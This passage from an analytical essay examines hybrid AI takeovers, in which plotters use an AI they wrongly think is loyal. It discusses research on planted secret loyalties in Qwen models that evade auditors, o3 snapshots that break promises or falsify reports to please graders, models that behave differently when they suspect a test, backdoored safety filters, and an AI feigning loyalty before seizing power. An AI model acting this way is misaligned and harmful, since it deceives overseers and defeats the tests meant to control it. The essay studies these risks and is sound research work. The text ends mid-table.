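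Yet coups accounted for more than two thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. McMahon and Slantchev argue that they happen because the army often knows more than the ruler about the threat he faces. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small keeps the army too weak to overthrow him, which leaves him exposed if the threat is large. One who thinks it is probably large builds a strong army, which turns on him if the threat is actually small. The risk of a coup therefore comes mainly from the ruler's uncertainty about the threat.

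Egypt in 1250 suggests that an army can also turn on its ruler after a threat has passed. The French invasion was a large threat that everyone could see, and the mamluks killed Turanshah less than a month after the French surrendered. McMahon and Slantchev's model ends once the army has faced the threat, but they suggest extending it to cover a ruler who has a strong army and no enemy left to keep it loyal.

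In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) adds that an army can betray a ruler without a coup by standing aside during a popular uprising. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the old one. In this account, a competent army is loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime, including the army's officers.

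### When the guard is an AI

The reassuring part of McMahon and Slantchev's result depends on the ruler knowing how serious the threat is. With an AI-run army he might not, because he would probably get much of that information from AI. If a misaligned AI overstated a foreign threat, it would push him to build a strong army against an enemy weaker than he thinks, which is the dangerous choice in their model.

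The outside threat also has to be a threat to the guard. A human general who seizes power still has to face the invader, but an AI might have reached an understanding with the AI on the other side, as Agent-4 does with its Chinese counterpart. For that AI, *T* could be close to zero even while the ruler believes war is imminent.

An AI might also have less to lose from a coup. A general who fails usually faces prison or death, but an AI with copies elsewhere may lose only some of them. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.05 in the example above, an army of strength 4 stays loyal only if the threat has a strength of at least 40, rather than about 3.3.

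The next term, *b*, is the value of loyal service. Soldiers want pay, rank, land and safety for their families, and rulers know from long experience how to provide these. Rulers also split armies into rival units and move officers around before they can build a following. A ruler who doesn't know what his AI wants can't tell whether he is giving it enough to keep it loyal, and dividing the work among many copies of one model gives him little protection if they all share an aim. Using rival models from different companies would be closer to splitting an army into rival units.

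Paine's argument also applies to AI. An AI could abandon a ruler during an uprising, especially if the rebels would need it to run the country afterwards. By the same reasoning, it would defend him most reliably against a movement that wanted to shut it down, and he might mistake this self-protection for loyalty.

In other ways a ruler has more power over an AI than any sultan had over his guards. Before he gives it weapons, he can run thousands of copies through simulated crises, study what happens inside them, and retrain or delete the model without risking a mutiny. Al-Salih learned which of his soldiers would stay only when a real disaster came. But a model that recognises a simulation can fake loyalty, and once it controls the army, the ruler faces the same danger as Turanshah if he tries to replace it.

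## Experiments on planted and mistaken loyalty

A ruler can test an AI before giving it weapons, and a regulator can test one if the developer allows it. Nobody has run such tests on an AI capable of staging a coup. But researchers have planted a loyalty in small models to see whether auditors could find it. They have also changed what larger models believed about their graders to see whether the models' good behaviour lasted.

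### A loyalty to one politician

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The principal was a real politician whom they don't name. The models were supposed to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism only when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician.

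The loyalty took hold equally well in models of all three sizes. The models encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most one conversation in 40 when the condition was missing, and at most one in 100 when the user's views favoured a different politician. In ordinary conversations their answers hardly differed from those of the original models. This secrecy would help a plotter, but a coup might well fail if the army carried out only 70% of his illegal orders.

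Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, without looking at their internals, and varied how much the auditor knew.

| Level | What the auditor knows | How often fixed tests revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Never |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | Never |
| 3 | The condition that sets off this loyalty, but not the principal | Never |
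| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the test and the model |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | The auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

The auditors ran five fixed tests. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer for it, or wrote the start of the private notes in which it planned its answer. They also had it write text without the usual conversational format and write both sides of a conversation. They ran each test 30 times on each model at each level.

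Once the auditors knew the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on the middle-sized model and 10% on the other two. Writing the start of the model's answer or notes for it revealed nothing in any of the three. Knowing the condition but not the politician, as auditors did at the third level, did not help.

Despite the low rates at the fourth level, an auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have found the loyalty. A 10% success rate means about three revealing answers in 30 attempts, and the original models never gave one. The zeros at the lower levels are not conclusive, because a test that works 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing 30 times in a row. Still, the auditors got nothing from any of the five tests on any of the models.

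Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. Its scores barely differed between the loyal models and the original ones until it was told both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal to anyone, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

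When Lamerton and Roger ran the fixed tests on the middle-sized model with full knowledge, it showed loyalty to the real principal in 18% of attempts and to each of four other politicians in 4% to 8%. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspected principal with other people.

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could run this comparison for every plausible pairing of person and condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider that impractical without a way to narrow the search. With 25 possible principals, 40 possible conditions and 20 audits per pairing, it would take 20,000 audits, and someone would have to judge the results of each.

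A plotter who planted the loyalty knows whom the model is meant to serve and under what condition, so he can check that the loyalty works. He knows nothing specific about any other aims the model might have, only that models can have hidden aims. The auditors found nothing when they knew only that much.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they inspected the models' training data. They made three mixtures in which doctored conversations were 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the total. They sampled 100 conversations at random from each and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

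| Doctored share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, doctored |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| About 3% | 3 | 1 |

Haiku gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the doctored conversations expected in a sample of that size. The counts are very small, and one conversation more or less would completely change the last row. But an investigator needs to find only one doctored conversation to become suspicious, and it will probably point to the principal, so the investigator can then question the model about the right person.

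The same models were harder to catch by questioning. They still acted on their loyalty in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, but even auditors who knew which politician the models were loyal to got a revealing answer in at most about 3% of attempts.

A more skilled plotter might use training data that looks innocent. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers passed a fondness for the United Kingdom from one company's model to another's through training data with every open reference to the country removed. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't stop it. Kwon points out that naming the UK as a favourite country is very far from secretly working out how to advance its interests, and nobody knows whether innocent-looking data could teach a model to do that.

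He also expects a broad loyalty to take more doctored data than a simple backdoor, which is a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger's results fit this, since a simple backdoor took far fewer examples to instil than their narrow loyalty did. More doctored data gives an inspector more chances to find some of it.

Their models are small by 2026 standards, and the models' loyalty is like a reflex. They don't consider whether anyone is watching or look for other ways to help the politician. Kwon notes that a strategically loyal AI would have to keep track of who its principal is and what he wants, spot opportunities, weigh the risk of getting caught and choose an action. Such an AI could be much better at deceiving an auditor who questions it. But it would have to do this reasoning even when it decided not to act, and tools for examining a model's internals might detect that. Lamerton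 and Roger didn't try such tools on their models. They cite earlier work in which simple versions detected planted backdoors, though it is unclear whether these would work on a model trained to evade them.

### Obeying whoever gives the marks

An AI may also obey a plotter for reasons unrelated to him. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a related problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work and training reinforces whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or it may learn to please the grader. Models of either kind behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, a plotter who trains an AI by rewarding loyal behaviour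 may be unable to tell from its obedience whether it is loyal to him or only seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model was following its grader or some other authority by changing what it believed each of them preferred. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts describing these preferences, and trained copies of the model on them. One copy might learn that the grader liked single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership liked double ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then used the marks it believed the grader liked, the model was following the grader. The researchers mostly chose trivial preferences like this one because neither option is better. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

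Researchers first tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. It did worst on the version trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

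They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. When the grader disagreed with the users or with OpenAI's leadership, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The snapshots' behavior changed much less in disagreements that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

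One task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its work without the tool. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
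| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late snapshot broke its promise 9% of the time and the early snapshot 24%, but the late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could get ahead by falsifying reports.

Neither table column involves a plan to take power, and the results come from unfinished snapshots on a limited range of tasks. They do show how obedience can be real and consistent but directed at the wrong thing. A plotter who tests his AI's loyalty is also grading it, and an AI that cares about his marks will obey him while he is giving them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek good marks for their own sake or to protect some other aim, and that their measurements can't distinguish the two. A model with another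 aim has no reason to keep pleasing the plotter once he can't retrain it or switch it off.

A plotter could adapt the method by training one copy of his AI to believe that he wants one thing and its auditors want the opposite, training another copy to believe the reverse, and seeing whose wishes the copies follow. This could expose an AI that was only trying to please the auditors. It would work less well on an AI with a goal such as keeping itself running, because that AI would side with whoever seemed more able to shut it down. If that was the plotter, the AI would look loyal to him.

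Regulators could run the same experiment, but only if the developer let them retrain copies of the model. Without retraining, models can guess what the tester is looking for. In some cases Højmark and colleagues quote, a model saw a stated conflict between the grader and someone else, took it for a trap, and gave the answer it thought would look good.

### When training spreads further than intended

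Jan Betley and colleagues ran the insecure-code study that Banerjee mentions. Their training examples contained no explicit statements about values, but the trained models endorsed violence and said that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. Training a model to cheat at its tasks can also have wide effects. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of an open OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and found that its tendency to follow the grader was more than twice as strong as the original model's.

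A planted loyalty might also attach to something slightly different from what the plotter intended. This happened to a small degree in one of Lamerton and Roger's models, a variant trained on less careful data. It responded to other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations where it should have refused, although the researchers think the true figure was closer to 13. Most of these errors involved politicians from the same part of the political spectrum as the intended one, so the model seems to have become loyal to a type of politician. If a general's AI made the same mistake, it might serve the next general just as well.

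Lamerton and Roger's main models didn't do this, so careful training can prevent it for a narrow behaviour that the trainer can test hundreds of times. A coup plotter needs the AI to serve him in situations that have never occurred, so he can't test it the same way.

A loyalty can also appear without anyone planting it. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that Forethought identifies as Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model turned out to be looking up Musk's stated opinions. xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of where it came from.

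Other models might develop a similar loyalty. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, loyalty to its makers is a simple aim for a model that knows who made it. Human writing also has many characters loyal to their creators.

It isn't clear that Grok was being loyal. The same post distinguishes an AI that promotes someone's interests from one that obeys him more readily than other people, and from one that thinks too highly of him or trusts his word too much. Looking up a founder's opinions fits the last description best. Such an AI has no particular wish to keep the founder in power, but a founder who noticed its deference could easily mistake it for loyalty.

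Accidental loyalties may also make planted ones easier to deny. If an investigator finds that a model favours the company's famous founder, the founder can say the model picked this up from all the text about him. That excuse would be less convincing from an engineer few people have written about, or if the loyalty seemed designed to escape detection.

### Planted loyalty and emergent misalignment as detection problems

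A defender looking for a planted loyalty has several advantages over one looking for an aim that emerged by accident.

| | Planted loyalty | Aim that emerged by accident |
|---|---|---|
| **What to look for** | Loyalty to someone on a finite list of people, companies and states | Almost anything |
| **How to provoke it** | Make the AI believe that its principal is present | No known way, unless someone guesses the aim |
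| **Traces** | Altered data, code or model files, and requests to the AI that did the work | Only the ordinary record of training |
| **Other companies' models** | Probably don't share it | May share it, because companies train models in similar ways |
| **After a discovery** | The company can dismiss or report the culprit and train again | The next training run may produce the same problem |

The finite list helps less than it seems to. Kwon points out that defenders can check a simple backdoor by entering the trigger and seeing what happens. To check loyalty to a person, they have to watch the model in many situations, compare how it treats that person with how it treats others, and rule out chance as the cause of any difference.

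*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests methods that need fewer resources. Auditors could send the same harmful request in the name of each person on the list and see whether the model is more willing to help one of them. They could also check the model's internal activity for signs that it treats one person as an authority. The post warns that a competent attacker would have trained the model to withstand the obvious versions of these tests.

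The AI might recognise its principal by a password, by information that only he would know, or by the way he writes. Auditors can imitate a writing style more easily than they can guess a password, but anyone who steals the password can command the AI.

The traces depend on who did the tampering and how. *AI Integrity* predicts that states would gain access by hacking, recruiting employees or compromising suppliers, while terrorists would have to doctor public data that a developer might later collect. It also predicts that fear of discovery would deter states less than employees, because an employee would face prosecution, while a state might face only diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions.

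Tampering also doesn't prove that a human did it, because a misaligned AI trying to pass its aims to its successor has to alter the same data, code and model files as a human plotter. Kwon argues that this helps defenders, who know where to watch because an AI can serve its principal in countless ways but can pass on its loyalty only through the process that produces the next model. The same applies to an AI with an accidental aim. But defenders need monitors they can trust, and Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 doctored examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter without otherwise weakening it much.

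Suppose each of three leading companies has a 10% chance of having a disloyal model. If different people plant the loyalties independently, the chance that all three models are disloyal is 0.1 cubed, or 0.1%. If the cause is instead a failure of current training methods that all three companies use, the chance could be close to 10%. Asking two rival models to check the third is therefore a good test for a planted loyalty but a much weaker one for an accidental aim.

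This advantage would disappear if one state had infiltrated all three companies, or if one company was so far ahead that no rival model could understand what its AI was doing.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on a probability. Suppose that, before any tests, a plotter thinks there is a 10% chance that his AI is feigning loyalty. Suppose also that 95% of loyal AIs pass his tests, since even a loyal AI sometimes makes mistakes, and that 80% of feigning AIs pass too. These figures are invented for illustration. If the AI passes:

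chance of feigned loyalty = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

Out of 1,000 such AIs, 900 would be loyal and 100 would be feigning loyalty. If 855 of the loyal ones and 80 of the feigning ones pass the tests, then 80 of the 935 that pass are feigning. A pass therefore lowers the plotter's doubt only from 10% to 8.6%. The contented company chief who needed 95% confidence to act would still have only about 91%.

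A failed test is more informative than a pass, but only 20 of the 65 AIs that fail, or about 31%, are feigning loyalty. A regulator who banned every AI that failed would ban more than two loyal AIs for each feigning one, and would still approve 80 of the 100 that were feigning.

The value of a pass depends on the difference between the two pass rates.

| Feigning AIs that pass | Chance of feigned loyalty after a pass |
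|---|---|
| 99% | 10.4% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The plotter learns nothing about an AI's loyalty from a test that loyal and feigning AIs pass equally often. If feigning AIs pass more often, a pass is slight evidence that the AI is feigning. That could happen if a loyal AI answered carelessly while a feigning one took care to give the answer the tester wanted.

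Running more tests helps if each gives an independent chance of catching an AI that feigns loyalty. With pass rates of 80% for such AIs and 95% for loyal ones, an AI would have to pass 14 tests to bring the chance that it is feigning loyalty down to about 1%, and only about half of loyal AIs would pass all 14.

Similar tests aren't independent, however, because an AI that can fool one can probably fool the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that four in five feigning AIs always pass and the rest always fail, while loyal AIs still randomly fail 5% of the time. The first pass lowers the chance of feigned loyalty to 8.6%, as before. But every later test removes a few more loyal AIs and no feigning ones, so further passes are a reason for more doubt, and after 14 the chance has risen to about 15%.

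For better evidence, a plotter needs tests that an AI faking loyalty can't anticipate, or tests in which pretending would mean giving up something it wants. Højmark and colleagues tried the first approach by retraining a model's beliefs. Reading the training data avoids the problem, because the AI has no chance to pretend unless it prepared the data itself.

### Models that suspect a test

Hiding a test from a model is getting harder. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of rounds of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In the accompanying technical report,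 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily pretending, since a loyal model would notice the same clues. The suspicion matters if it changes what the model does.

The evidence on whether models behave better when tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests at OpenAI with the same models in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, improving its results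 if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

The purpose of a loyalty test is usually easy to guess. An AI that receives a message, supposedly from the chief, asking for help with something illegal has few explanations to consider besides a loyalty test. If Hsu and Arnesen's result carries over, the plotter should worry less about whether his AI recognises a test than about whether it can guess what is being tested.

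At least one model seems to behave better when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

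Anthropic has looked for this effect inside Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's automated audits, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

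Without that estimate, nobody can tell which row of the table above applies to a real loyalty test. If feigning AIs recognised the test and their pass rate rose from 80% to 95%, a pass would not change how much the plotter doubted the AI's loyalty.

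## How risk taxonomies classify the same story

Researchers, companies and governments sort the harms AI might cause into categories so that they can plan for each. A hybrid takeover is hard to classify because a human starts it and an AI ends up in control. Suppose the fictional chief of OpenBrain believes he has made Agent-4 loyal to him, takes over the country with its help, comes to depend on it and then loses control to it. In each of four published taxonomies, this story falls into several categories, and part of it sometimes fits none of them.

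The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI risks into three categories: malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which AI systems fail or operate outside their intended limits; and systemic risks, which are wider harms to society. This description comes from a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

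Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk that guide their safety work at Google DeepMind:

- Misuse: a user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing only one of them would not have prevented it.

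Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from existing frameworks. The March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. For most of these, the researchers recorded whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these three questions also has an "other" answer, and each risk gets exactly one answer per question.

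*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions. One dimension, "entity", records whether a risk comes from humans, AI or a combination of the two.

### The chief's story, stage by stage

None of these researchers classifies a hybrid takeover, so the table applies their definitions to each stage of the chief's story.

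| Stage | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues (cause, intent, timing) | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI feigns loyalty** | Malfunction (loss of control) | Misalignment | AI, intentional, before deployment | Sudden loss of control |
| **The chief stages his coup** | Malicious use | Misuse, or no heading | Human, intentional, after deployment | Misuse by humans, as with biological weapons |
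| **He comes to depend on the AI** | Systemic risk (human autonomy) | Misalignment, if the AI entrenches itself on purpose | Other, other, after deployment | Gradual loss of control |
| **The AI displaces him** | Malfunction (loss of control) | Misalignment | AI, intentional, after deployment | Sudden loss of control |

The coup fits worst in DeepMind's taxonomy. Its definitions of misuse and misalignment both refer to the developer's intent, but they don't specify whose intent counts as the developer's, and here the chief runs the company. If his intent counts, an AI that helps him overthrow the government is doing what its developer wants, so the coup is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a structural risk either, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. If the company's official rules count instead, he is a rogue user and the coup is misuse.

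A president's coup could count as both misuse and misalignment. If he uses his army's AI on protesters, he is misusing it, because the company that built it presumably didn't intend that use. If the AI knows this and obeys him anyway, it is knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. That fits a literal reading of the definition of misalignment, even if the AI is loyal to the president.

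In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a coup seems to fit most naturally under malicious use. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists the risks under that heading as criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It lists the systemic risks as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A ministry could therefore prepare for every risk on these lists without discussing a coup.

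How to classify the chief's reliance on the AI depends on whose intent counts. Chin treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, with AI spreading through society and weakening it bit by bit without any single agent causing the harm. This fits the chief, who replaces one official after another for what seem good reasons, but the AI may have intended this outcome from the start.

Slattery and colleagues face the same difficulty at the last stage. They call an outcome intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, but displacement is an expected result of the AI's goal and an unexpected result of the chief's.

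Someone who entered the whole story as a single risk would probably have to answer "other" to all three questions. For cause, "other" covers both risks that arise from human-AI interaction and risks whose descriptions leave the cause unclear. About a fifth of the coded risks are marked "other" for cause, so anyone searching the database for hybrid takeovers would have to read roughly 300 entries.

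The repository also sorts risks by type of harm, and there a risk can have more than one label. The chief's story could go under both "power centralization" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But the labels don't show which came first, or that one led to the other. They would apply equally to a country that suffered a coup and an unrelated AI accident. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't capture interactions between risks.

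Chin comes closest to the hybrid, though by accident. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. The army stands for the AI and the elected government for humanity. The analogy is apt because the conspirators prepared in secret and left the government little chance to respond. Allende had also appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army less than three weeks earlier, believing he would defend the constitution.

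The paper covers AI-enabled authoritarian rule elsewhere, in a short passage after its discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because in both cases humans deliberately use a capable AI to do harm. In a hybrid takeover, the plotters turn on the government and seize power, as Pinochet did to Allende, and the AI then does the same to the plotters. Chin's "combination of humans and AI" would describe this well, but none of the six risks has that value. The only measure listed for that value is frameworks for human-AI collaboration, which would hardly help here because the collaboration itself is the danger.

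### Why the headings are separate

Shah and colleagues group risks by which actor has bad intent because defending against a malicious person differs from defending against a malicious AI. To prevent misuse, a developer restricts who can use dangerous capabilities, watches for suspicious requests and protects the model from theft. To prevent harm from misalignment, it tries to give the model the right aims, and also treats it as an untrusted insider in case that fails. They note that these areas overlap, for example when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. They expect defences from both areas to be mostly enough in such cases, but say future work should look for defences specific to combinations.

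Scenario writers separate AI takeover from AI-enabled coups because they want to change one thing at a time. Forethought presents the two as parallel three-step stories that both begin with the development of superhuman AI. In the takeover story, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, while in the coup story, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. This makes it easy to see how much the two risks have in common, but it also means that every coup story assumes an AI that is really under control, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario about the company chief. A hybrid needs a different middle step, in which a small group wrongly believes that it controls the AI, and a fourth step after the coup.

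Estimates of total risk also need categories that don't overlap. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much a society should pay to avoid the dangers of an AI takeover. They leave out deliberate misuse by malevolent people, which they call an additional channel of harm that makes the total risk larger than the one they model. That is a reasonable simplification, but adding an estimate for coups to one for takeovers would count every hybrid twice if both estimates include hybrids. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 12%, the chance of an AI-enabled coup is 8%, and three percentage points of each are hybrids. The sum is 20%, but the chance that at least one of the two happens is 17%. If neither estimate includes hybrids, the total omits them.

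The headings also follow a division among experts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published views into three camps. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that people will lose control of superintelligent AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without upending the economy or the balance of power.

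The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. The dominance camp therefore worries about which humans will win, while the extinction camp expects that none will. A hybrid takeover could result if a plotter acted on the dominance doctrine and the extinction camp turned out to be right about control. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the camps, so the hybrid isn't an unfamiliar idea to either. But people who have already decided whether AI can be controlled have little reason to study a scenario in which plotters wrongly believe they can control it.

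### Misalignment or misuse?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present the two as a dilemma. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as future AI that is better than humans at practically every kind of intellectual work, and they assume it could dominate humanity if it tried.

If such an AI is misaligned, it might take over. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so most AIs with goals of their own would have a reason to gain them and to stop people from interfering. If the AI is aligned, it pursues the goals of the people who control it. Those people gain a degree of power that, the two philosophers argue, plausibly nobody can be trusted with. The people in control could seize power in secret, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders.

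Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the dilemma is strict. A misaligned AI might have only limited goals, or act on learned habits rather than long-range plans, though they doubt that this would make it safe. An AI could also be aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, leaving nobody to use it against. But they argue that many current alignment techniques do involve a trade-off. For instance, training a model on human feedback makes it more useful and predictable, and a would-be dictator could do little with a model that lacked these qualities.

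The trade-off depends on the claim that operators cannot use an unaligned AI to establish a totalitarian dictatorship, because they cannot get it to act reliably on their goals. This is true of an AI that openly disobeys, but one that feigns loyalty acts reliably on the plotters' goals for as long as it needs them.

| The AI | Can the plotters take power with it? | Can they keep power? |
|---|---|---|
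| **Loyal to the plotters** | Yes | Yes |
| **Openly misaligned** | No | No |
| **Misaligned and feigning loyalty** | Yes | No |

The dilemma covers the first two rows. In the third, the public suffers the misuse catastrophe and then the takeover catastrophe. This can happen because a coup requires only that the AI appear aligned. The philosophers could reply that plotters who soon lose a dictatorship never controlled it, and that lasting rule still requires real alignment. That seems correct, but the plotters don't know that their rule won't last, so the AI's lack of real alignment doesn't stop them from trying.

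Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come close to describing this case when they distinguish two forms of alignment. An AI is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, even if they won't match once the group's goals change. It is dynamically aligned if it keeps up with such changes indefinitely. They think static alignment makes long plans for misuse harder to carry out, because the AI's goals and its users' goals may drift apart before the plan is complete. An AI feigning loyalty has goals that never matched the plotters', but it follows each change in their wishes as closely as a dynamically aligned AI would, so the plotters can carry out a plan that takes years.

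In a footnote, the two philosophers set aside another possibility, in which alignment techniques work but not reliably enough, and a false impression of safety makes people less cautious, which makes misuse easier. A hybrid takeover is an extreme case of this, because the false impression persuades the plotters to act.

A technique that improves an AI's real aims makes an AI takeover less likely but may make a human dictatorship easier. One that only removes the visible signs of bad aims makes the dictatorship easier and does nothing to prevent the takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn similarly that partial alignment could bring the worst of both worlds. They also report that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that human feedback instils, which suggests that such behaviour may be superficial.

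### Human takeover or AI takeover?

In the discussion of Forethought's report, Finnveden asked whether a coup counts as a human takeover or an AI takeover if the AIs are almost guaranteed to end up in power afterward. In this scenario, the human leader believes he is in charge, but the AIs use him for a while only because he is convenient for international politics.

If takeovers are classified by who made the plan and gave the orders, this is a human takeover, even if the leader loses everything a year later. If they are classified by who ends up in control, it was an AI takeover from the first day. If they are classified by who could overrule whom, it is a human takeover until the AI displaces the leader and an AI takeover afterward.

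Finnveden thought the choice of label made no difference to the practical question of how much a successful coup lowers the remaining risk of AI takeover. He had argued that an AI which hands power to the coup leader is probably aligned, and so unlikely to take over later. The puzzling case is an exception to this argument only if it counts as a human takeover, because the AI will probably take over soon afterwards. If it counts as an AI takeover, the argument doesn't apply, because no human takeover succeeded. The chance that an AI ends up ruling the country is the same under either label.

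The label would matter more to people trying to undo the coup. If they think a human has taken over, they might arrest him, bargain with him or force him to hold elections. These efforts could succeed and still leave the AI in the ministries and the army. The AI would then have to feign loyalty to the new government, and the change of ruler might make people feel the danger had passed.

People usually choose such labels in hindsight. Historians often date British rule in Bengal from the battle of Plassey, although the battle put Mir Jafar on the throne. They can do this because they know what happened later. Someone living through the months after an AI-enabled coup would not know whether the AIs were sure to win, which is a given in Finnveden's example.

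### Recording four facts about control

A new heading for hybrid takeovers could add to the confusion over terms. Slattery and colleagues built their repository partly because researchers already use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. The new heading would also be less helpful than the existing ones for choosing safeguards. An engineer who knows that the danger is a malicious user can restrict access, and one who knows that it is a misaligned model can limit what the model can reach, but the word "hybrid" alone doesn't point to either measure.

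Combining the two sets of defences works less well when the plotter runs the developer, because both then depend on him. He decides who gets access to the model, who reads its logs and whether to retrain it. Defences against misuse would take some of these powers from him, but somebody must still hold them to defend against misalignment. People considering only one of the risks might never ask who else should be able to switch the model off, though the answer would matter for both.

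One alternative is to keep the headings and add a short record to each scenario, listing who starts the power grab, who the plotters think is in control afterwards, who actually is, and when the difference becomes apparent. The table does this for several of the cases.

| Case | Who starts it | Who the plotters think is in control | Who is in control | When the difference shows |
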